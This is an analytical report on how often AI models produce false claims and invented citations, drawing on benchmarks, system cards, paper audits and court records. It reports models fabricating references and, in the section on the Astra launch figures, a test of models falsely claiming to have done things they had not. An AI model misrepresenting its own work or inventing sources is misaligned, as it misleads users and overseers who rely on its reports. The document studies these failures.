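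By the start of November, Opus 5.5 had passed Fable 5.1 on v1.1 with a net score of 48, according to Artificial Analysis. Given that score and an accuracy of 66% or less at maximum effort, it was wrong on at most about 18% of the questions, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 was wrong on 24% of the questions on the re-scored v1 board, but the new questions could account for part of that difference.

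### The effect of effort

More effort usually means more correct answers. Its effect on wrong answers differs between developers, as these March results from Jackson and colleagues show:

| Model | Settings compared | Change in correct answers | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | medium to xhigh | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | medium to high | +1.8 | +8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | low to high | +8.8 | −4.8 |
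| Claude Opus 4.6 | reasoning off to max | +1.2 | −8.8 |

With longer reasoning, the OpenAI models seem to have answered questions they would otherwise have declined, and they got more of those wrong than right. Reasoning improved Opus 4.6's accuracy only a little, but it led the model to abstain on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. This may be because OpenAI's training at the time rewarded reaching an answer and Anthropic's rewarded checking one, though the scores alone can't establish that.

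The difference in effort settings affects the record. Wrong answers rose by 13 points from GPT-5.1 at high effort to GPT-5.2 at xhigh. More than half of that rise disappears when GPT-5.2 runs at medium effort. It was then wrong on 38% of the questions, still 6 points more than GPT-5.1, though its accuracy was the same. This comparison doesn't isolate the model's own contribution, because medium is a step below the setting used for GPT-5.1.

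GPT-6 Astra had a better net score on this test at high effort than at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists medium as the default, so anyone who doesn't change the setting is using neither. OpenAI has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers' own launch figures can hide these differences. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the highest score at any effort level for each test. A buyer can't reproduce all of those scores with one setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations.

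### Accuracy and model size

Artificial Analysis has noted a strong relationship among open-weight models between accuracy and size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). It treats Fable 5's high accuracy as a hint that the model is larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. A common, stronger interpretation is that accuracy depends on size, while developers choose in training how willing a model is to abstain.

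Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family is a convenient test because its models come from one developer and one generation. These are the March results with reasoning on, except that the smallest model has only one listed result:

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 13% | 80% |
| 9 | 15% | 82% |
| 27 | 21% | 80% |
| 35 | 20% | 84% |
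| 122 | 25% | 85% |
| 397 | 31% | 89% |

Among the Qwen models, accuracy rises by about 9 points for every tenfold increase in size from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. There is one small exception, between the 27-billion and 35-billion models, plausibly because the larger one uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any given token while the smaller one uses all of them. Hallucination rates don't fall with size. If anything, the larger models guess more, and the smallest abstains most.

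Size explains much less of the difference in accuracy when the comparison includes other developers or generations. Google's older Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, had 12% accuracy, slightly below the Qwen model with 4 billion. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, as Jackson and colleagues noted. Extending the Qwen line to that size predicts 40% accuracy, and Grok 4 had 41%. But a model on the same line would need about 170 trillion parameters to reach Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. Even the steeper slope between the two largest Qwen models gives 32 trillion, more than ten times the size of Grok 4. Google has not published Gemini 3 Pro's size, but better training data or methods are likelier than size to explain most of that gap. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how large a closed model is.

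### Abstention as a training choice

The best evidence that training determines abstention comes from models that started as the same network. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B, and other developers trained its pretrained version further in their own ways. On the March board, Jackson and colleagues reported 19% accuracy and a 75% hallucination rate for Meta's own version. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B had 16% and 69%. Hermes 4 70B, from Nous Research, had 18% and 80% with reasoning off, and 23% and 95% with it on. Across these results, accuracy varied by about 7 points and the hallucination rate by about 26.

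Hallucination rates have also changed much more than accuracy between versions of a model. The February 2026 update of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash cut its hallucination rate from 91% to 48%, while its accuracy fell by 5 points. Z AI's GLM-5 is about twice as large as GLM-4.7, yet its accuracy was 2 points lower. Its hallucination rate was 34%, compared with 90% for GLM-4.7. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, and by April a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest on the leaderboard at 17%. The largest accuracy gain among the model changes examined here was 17 points, for Gemini 3 Pro.

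The GLM comparison also shows why the two halves of the claim can't be fully separated. A model that declines more questions will decline some it would have got right, which lowers its accuracy without any loss of knowledge. How many it loses this way depends on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5.1's attempt rate was about 20 points lower than GPT-5's. Since 45% of GPT-5's answers were right, withholding answers at random to reach that lower rate would have reduced accuracy by 9 points, but GPT-5.1's accuracy was only 3 points lower.

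| Change of model | Fewer questions attempted | Accuracy loss if withheld at random | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash to its February update | 34.5 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 18.4 | 10.7 | 0.7 |

In each case, most of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The estimate for Gemini probably overstates how well it chose which answers to withhold, because any new knowledge in 3.1 Pro would have offset the loss of correct answers that it withheld. Developers can train a model to abstain more, and a very small model can reach a hallucination rate of 1% by declining nearly everything. Abstaining on the right questions takes an additional ability, and Argon seems to have a good deal of it, since only 4% of the answers it attempted were wrong.

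Artificial Analysis now gives developers a direct reason to reduce errors in answers from memory. Its current Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the hallucination rate, with lower rates scoring higher. Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra each cut the hallucination rate by about 41 percentage points in one release. A cut of that size adds about 2 points to the index, as much as a rise of 20 percentage points in accuracy would.

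## The record for answers drawn from documents, web search and live products

Web search removes most of the errors models make on short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that a version with search answered 90% correctly. GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so more than half of GPT-5's remaining misses could be mistakes in the answer key.

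Models make errors more often in longer work, even when they have good sources. A model may add a detail that isn't in the document, or cite a real article for a claim that isn't in it. Newer models make these errors less often on most tests, but the improvement depends heavily on the task and on whether the tester scores individual claims or whole responses.

### Summaries of supplied documents

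Since 2023, Vectara has tracked how often models add unsupported statements to summaries. On its original set of about a thousand short documents, GPT-4 had an error rate of 1.8%, GPT-4o 1.49% and GPT-5 1.4%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. GPT-5 therefore produced about four fewer faulty summaries than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, newer models from other developers, did worse than GPT-4, with rates of 2.6% and 4.8%.

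Rates this low also depend on the classifier that flags the errors. If it wrongly flagged one faithful summary in a hundred, about ten of GPT-5's 14 errors would be false alarms. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, cites the limits of automatic detection as a reason for Vectara's later work on measurement. It also finds that models often add unsupported information or contradict the text even when they have the relevant documents.

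Vectara designed its newer dataset to be hard for models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 produced faulty summaries for more than 10% of the documents, or at least 770. That is enough to compare releases properly, because at that error rate a difference of one percentage point between two models is about twice its standard error.

One explanation for high error rates among strong models is that reasoning leads them to add inferences. A model summarising a sales report might write that revenue rose because of a new product, when the report gives only the revenue and the launch date. The inference may be correct, but the report doesn't support it.

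HalluHard provides some evidence on this, although it tests cited answers instead of summaries. On its legal questions, Fan and colleagues extracted 1,267 claims from GPT-5.2's answers with reasoning off, and 46% were unsupported. At high reasoning effort, they extracted 1,477 claims from the same number of questions, and 26% were unsupported. Medium effort (34%) did worse than low (29%), however, and effort made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5.

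Both effects can occur in summaries too, and a test that counts whole summaries may then show a decline in reliability. Suppose an older model writes 10 claims per summary and gets 1.5% of them wrong, while a newer one writes 15 and gets 1.2% wrong. If errors are independent, the shares of faulty summaries are

older model: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ = 14%

newer model: 1 − 0.988¹⁵ = 17%

An editor who checks every claim would find the newer model more accurate per claim, but would have more summaries to correct.

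### Long answers with and without search

FACTS Search and HalluHard both give models access to search, but they measure different things. Google's FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine, Brave, so differences in score come from the models. Google's model led the leaderboard at launch. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* called for scepticism about that result, though it credited Google with keeping some questions private, documenting the method and accepting models from other developers. It also warned that newsrooms have messier inputs and less time than any benchmark allows for.

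HalluHard uses each developer's own search, so it comes closer to testing the product a customer buys. Fan and colleagues gave each model an opening question and had another language model write two follow-ups based on the conversation. For law, research and medicine, they used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each field and checked up to five claims per response, or at most 1,500 claims per field. For coding, they used all 200 opening questions and failed the whole response if it contained an invented package, import or function call. The average in the table therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

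| Field | GPT-5 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 46.9% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 87.3% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 83.8% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 41.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 64.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

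These rates are high partly because a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure. The material is also obscure. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

All of these models date from 2025 and have successors. The rate fell by 9 to 13 points in every field between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Search made a bigger difference than the change of model, lowering GPT-5.2's average by 16 points and halving Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2 was more reliable than Opus without search but less reliable with it, so a buyer who relied on closed-book scores would have picked the wrong one of the two for research with search.

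Search did not reduce errors in every subject. With search, GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions rose by 2 points and Opus 4.5's on coding questions rose by 3, though both increases are small enough to be chance. Some of the legal questions come from bar exams and ask how a rule applies to invented facts, such as whether a court should admit a witness's testimony about what a defendant planned to do. Finding the rule online may not help much if the hard part is applying it.

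For Claude Fable 5, the effect of search is harder to establish because Anthropic's safety system refused some prompts and diverted others to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the system screened for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and that in Claude Code, a programming tool some testers used, only a separate log recorded the switch. HalluHard's medical questions include one on how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, which a biology filter might well flag. If the system diverted different questions in the runs with and without search, the difference in scores combines the effect of search with the effect of changing models. When reports about Fable 5 conflict, it is best to check the benchmark's own leaderboard and find out how many of the answers came from Fable.

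### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search largely stopped the models from citing nonexistent sources or getting citation details wrong. On the research questions, it reduced such failures from 28% of claims to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. It was less effective at making the models report the content of their sources correctly.

The total failure rate includes both problems. Removing the failed references gives the chance that a claim with a correct reference still lacks support:

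(total failures − failed references) ÷ (100 − failed references)

For GPT-5.2 with search, that is (52.6 − 6.4) ÷ 93.6 = 49%.

| Model, research questions | Failed references | Unsupported claims among those with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), with search | 6.4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 24% |

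Someone who checked only that each of GPT-5.2's sources existed would have wrongly accepted about half of the remaining claims. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the problem to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly in that format, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they might have seen little more than a title and abstract.

The choice of sources probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to report correctly because their full text is usually on an open page. A researcher who needs the original study could still prefer GPT's sources, but would have to read them.

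With search, GPT-5.2 had content failures on 52% of claims and Opus on 30%. The automatic grader's mistakes are too small to account for the difference. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates spend about ten hours annotating more than 120 claims from ten responses. The grader agreed with them on 97% of the references and 88% of the decisions about content, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the content decisions. Even if every disagreement over content went the same way, it would move a rate by about 12 points.

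In the three fields that require citations, the models also did worse in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues argue that a model treats its earlier mistakes as part of the context and builds on them. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since a model wrote them and they could require more detail about anything in the first answer. In coding, the models did better in later turns because conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to a single function. Starting a new conversation for each legal or medical question would at least stop earlier errors from carrying over.

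### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also tests its models on prompts taken from or modelled on ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checks the replies for factual errors, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error.

The most useful figures compare three releases from 2025. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* took the two middle columns below from OpenAI's system card, which describes a test on thousands of prompts. The last column comes from Mashable's report on OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in *GPT‑5.2* (2025).

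| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Hallucination rate without browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

The middle columns are probably for models with web browsing, which would explain their much lower rates. If so, GPT-5.1 had a lower error rate than GPT-5 without browsing but a higher one with it. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in every column. AINews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work* reported OpenAI's headline figure that GPT-5.2 gave 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1. That is close to the 34% fall in the third column and about twice the 14% fall in the last.

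A rate of 0.8% per claim sounds negligible, but 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses had a major error. For so few wrong claims to affect so many responses, the average response must have contained at least seven claims:

5.8 ÷ 0.8 = 7.25

When a model makes more claims per response, its responses can contain errors almost as often even if each claim is more reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, according to *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the model's system card. OpenAI attributed the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims. If the first figure means that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%, GPT-5.5 made about a quarter more claims per response (0.97 ÷ 0.77 = 1.26). Someone who needs a whole response to be correct would have gained almost nothing from the upgrade.

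The prompts in that comparison came from conversations in which users had flagged an error. According to the commentary, this gives any new model a small advantage, much as on SimpleQA. OpenAI has since published results for other kinds of prompts. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations.

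In August 2026, GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the models on three sets of prompts: high-stakes prompts, flagged conversations, and prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were more than 60% lower on high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so an overall figure for Luna would depend on the mix of prompts.

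Multiplying the two reductions on high-stakes prompts suggests that Sol makes about a fifth as many wrong claims as GPT-5.3 Instant:

(1 − 0.525) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.19

That holds only if OpenAI kept the same prompts and grader and GPT-5.5 Instant stayed the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, which may have changed the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol also has two versions, because the August update went to ordinary ChatGPT while ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex kept the July version.

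OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which a user flagged an error. It records whether a new response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning. Measuring repeated errors is a useful check on known failures, but a model could avoid all of them and still make new mistakes.

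OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a more specific figure, from what it called an internal hallucination benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to trace Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the setup and the run. A variation of a few points is nearly as large as a 4% rate itself. Both rates fell and then returned to exactly their original values, which looks more like a change of setup than chance. The system card doesn't give the number of test items, so outsiders can't calculate how much chance variation to expect.

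The benchmark may not measure errors about the world. In the announcement, OpenAI lists it among the alignment tests and says Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. That is close to the ratio between Sol's 12.2% and Astra's 4.2% on the benchmark, which is 2.9. If the two results are the same, the 4.2% is the rate at which Astra falsely claimed to have done something or to be able to do it, and it doesn't belong in a series of factual error rates.

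### Chatbots on news and public questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions the public might ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes its first benchmark in 2026, for which staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

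Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claim associated with the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated figures or policies as current. Several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations. This kind of error is easy to miss because the source is real and the statement is true in part of the country. One model sometimes failed to give a coherent answer.

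Asking the same question every day catches errors that a single test would miss. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer one day in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the error, while 70 daily tests are almost certain to find it. But repetition doesn't widen the range of questions. Seventy runs of 22 questions produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but one badly chosen question still affects 4.5% of them. The benchmark is therefore better for measuring how stable a chatbot's answers are than for estimating how often it is wrong about public affairs in general.

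A separate analysis by Full Fact (2026) found more serious failures. In August, several models repeated misinformation when staff asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the claims. Before publication, a model with search might have found mostly posts repeating the claim. Afterwards a correction was online, but the models either didn't find it or didn't give it enough weight. The two results are compatible because voter ID rules have authoritative official pages, while a new fake image may have none. A newsroom verifying new claims has to plan for cases where no authoritative page exists.

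### Why rates in use differ from rates on hard questions

Published rates for GPT-5 alone run from about 1% to 65%:

| Test | Sources available to the model | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers on well-documented topics | None | Wrong claims | About 1% |
| ChatGPT-like prompts | Probably web search | Wrong claims | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT-like prompts | Probably web search | Responses with a major error | 7.3% |
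| Vectara, original dataset | The document | Summaries with unsupported statements | 1.4% |
| Vectara, newer dataset | The document | Summaries with unsupported statements | Above 10% |
| SimpleQA | Web search | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| HalluHard | None | Unsupported claims, or faulty responses in coding | 65% |

LongFact and HalluHard differ mostly in difficulty and citations, since the model had no search in either. Obscure facts are especially hard. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about paintings and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about real but little-known ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure work to prompt a guess.

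Everyday use contains fewer such questions, so its error rate is lower. Suppose 5% of an organisation's requests are hard and the model gets 40% of them wrong, while it gets 2% of the rest wrong. The overall rate is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

If a new model halves errors on the hard requests and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall rate falls by about a quarter, to 2.9%. A test made up of hard questions would show errors falling by half. In a specialist law office where 60% of requests are hard, the original model would be wrong on 25% of all requests. OpenAI accordingly warns that its error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use. An average for ChatGPT would be just as misleading if applied to the law office.

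Low error rates are also harder to measure, because an automatic grader's false alarms can outnumber the real errors, as they could on Vectara's original documents. A hospital or court auditing a low error rate therefore needs people to check the errors the grader reports.

OpenAI already estimates how often other kinds of failure occur in live use. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it sampled past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and used automatic labels to find disallowed content. It forecast about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. When it simulated GPT-5.5 the same way, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. For hallucinations, OpenAI instead used conversations that users had flagged. The sampling method would be the same for factual errors, but grading would take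 more work because the grader has to look up the facts.

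## The record for citations

Some newer models invent far fewer references than the models they replaced, but invented references are becoming more common in journals and court filings. The share of references that failed a database check fell by three quarters from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, while the share of biomedical papers containing a fabricated reference rose tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. Both trends are possible because the number of invented references in circulation also depends on how much people use the models, how many references each answer contains and how many fakes people catch.

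### References written from memory

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026).

Naser's own audit asked ten models for references in four fields and checked nearly 70,000 of them against three scholarly databases. A program scored each reference out of 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication. Naser counted scores below 80 as hallucinations, then repeated the count with a threshold of 65. Two pairs of models show the change from one generation to the next:

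| Change of model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 | References given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% | 7,824 to 3,555 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% | 7,745 to 6,834 |

The stricter threshold also rejects real papers with garbled details. A model with web access checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 genuine, so the looser threshold better measures whether a source exists. On that measure, OpenAI's rate fell by a little under half. Most of its improvement at the stricter threshold came from getting details right, because 29% of GPT-4o mini's references fell between the two thresholds, compared with 2% of GPT-5 mini's. Claude Haiku got worse at both thresholds.

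*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) uses "fabrication" for a citation to a paper that doesn't exist and "metadata mismatch" for a citation to a real paper with a wrong title, author, year or link. A test that counts both will give a higher error rate than one that counts only fabrications.

GPT-5 mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o mini to the same prompts. At the looser threshold, the number of invented references fell 75%, from about 1,300 to 330, although the rate fell only 44%.

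Some models lower their fabrication rates by declining to give references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% without web search. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate over all responses, but it answered only about half the time. If the 10.2% is its rate, about a fifth of its answers contained a fabricated reference.

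### Why these rates do not form a series

The published rates for OpenAI's models are 55% for GPT-3.5, 18% for GPT-4, 45% for GPT-4o mini, 11% for GPT-5 mini and 51% for GPT-5. These rates rise and fall across a mix of small and large models, and they come from three different tests. The GPT-5 figure comes from *GhostCite*, in which Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and counted a reference as invented if no real title closely matched it. In that study, the rates ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

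Two models appear in both Naser's audit and GhostCite, so they can show whether a correction would link the two:

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, threshold 80 | Naser, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

No single correction reconciles GhostCite's rates with Naser's main results. From the first to the second, DeepSeek's rate doubles while Maverick's falls by a quarter. Using the looser threshold makes the two rates for DeepSeek agree but makes the gap for Maverick much wider.

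Part of the difference comes from the academic field. Naser found that models invented 27% of references in artificial intelligence and 50% in structural engineering. GhostCite found an average rate of 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek, the best model in GhostCite, had a rate of 3% in computer vision but 53% in the miscellaneous computer science category.

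Models also invent more references when the prompt asks for recent work. In Naser's test, they invented 74% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work, and all ten models did worse on recent work. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the dates on the references: 28% of those dated 2000 were invented, and 99% of those dated 2025. A model's training data contains few discussions of a new paper, and none if the paper came out after the data ended. A test that asks for "recent" papers can therefore become easier or harder from one model release to the next, depending on how long before the test each model's training data ended.

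Xu and colleagues also required 10, 20 or 30 references per prompt, whereas Naser's prompts let models give fewer. A quota may lead a model to fabricate references when it can't produce enough real ones. But asking for 30 instead of 10 had no consistent effect on the rates, so the quota probably explains only part of the gap between the audits.

### Links from search and deep research

Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from letting models search the web, but Fan and colleagues found that web search removed most nonexistent or misdescribed references. Some of the difference may be because Fan and colleagues used each developer's own search, while Xu and colleagues reached every model through an outside service.

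When a model searches the web, it often cites web addresses, which can also be fake. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave when answering 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of it. The archive misses some pages, so a few of those links may once have worked.

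Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Pooled together, the agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The agents' average is misleading, though, because almost three quarters of their links came from Google's:

| System | Links per question | Invented | Invented links per question |
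|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 16 | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, search | 17 | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, search | 4 | 8.8% | 0.3 |

OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than GPT-4o with search but gave about four times as many invented links per question.

Dead links are easy to catch automatically. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of links still failed because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

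A working link doesn't guarantee an accurate reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used search to write entries for reference lists. They searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, but their accuracy on those papers was 65%. A link checker also doesn't detect when a real source fails to support the claim it is cited for, which happened often in Fan and colleagues' tests.

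### Invented references in published papers

The largest audit of published work covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up each title in two large indexes, removed sources that weren't academic, repaired badly extracted titles and tried the remainder in Google Scholar. Some references still had no match, but many of those were real works that the databases didn't list. The researchers therefore didn't try to decide which individual references were fake. They used the unmatched rate from before late 2022, when it was fairly stable, as a baseline for ordinary errors:

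estimated invented share = unmatched share now − baseline unmatched share

By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, all collections of preprints (papers that authors post before journal review). It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The method could overcount if authors have started citing more real works that no database lists, and it could undercount because it doesn't count fake references that use a real title.

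In a study for *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues audited PubMed Central in a different way. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares their study with Zhao's. Topaz and colleagues checked about 97 million references with an identification number. They counted a reference as fabricated if the number led to a different work and the title was missing from the major databases. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

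The audits show that the problem is growing, but their figures for its size differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many, 8,140, in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The method in Topaz's *Lancet* paper can't detect fake references that lack an identification number, so its count is better read as a minimum. Zhao's method catches more, but its estimate depends on the baseline staying constant. The tenfold rise is therefore better established than either total.

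Existing safeguards stop few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. Some of these may be real works that the databases missed, which a journal would have no reason to remove.

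Hand checks of conference papers give smaller numbers but firmer evidence that particular references are fake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that the number of papers with at least one invented reference at three leading computational linguistics conferences rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of the total) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found 3 invented references at a large computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

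Xu and colleagues measured a gentler rise at eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Their count started from a higher level because it includes real works cited with badly wrong titles, an error human authors made long before chatbots.

Computational linguistics had the lowest rate of any field in GhostCite, and AI and language processing had the lowest in Naser's study. Yet the share of affected papers at the main computational linguistics conferences rose ninefold in a year. Researchers in the field were probably early and heavy users of the models. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that arXiv subjects with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references.

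Conferences now check for fake references, which will change the counts again. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that the AI conference ICLR ran an automatic checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed fakes, but the checker had a significant false-positive rate. Badalova and Mayr tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker found 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If it did equally well on 10,000 references of which 40 were fake, it would catch about 39 fakes and wrongly flag about 5,000 good references. These figures are rough because the test was small, but with that many false positives, the number of flagged references is not a reliable count of fakes.

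### Court filings and legal research tools

Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher and law lecturer, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, which are usually citations to invented cases. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Fakes that nobody noticed are missing, and many entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

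At the end of 2025 the database had about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,184. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving a lawyer by year of decision:

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
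| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

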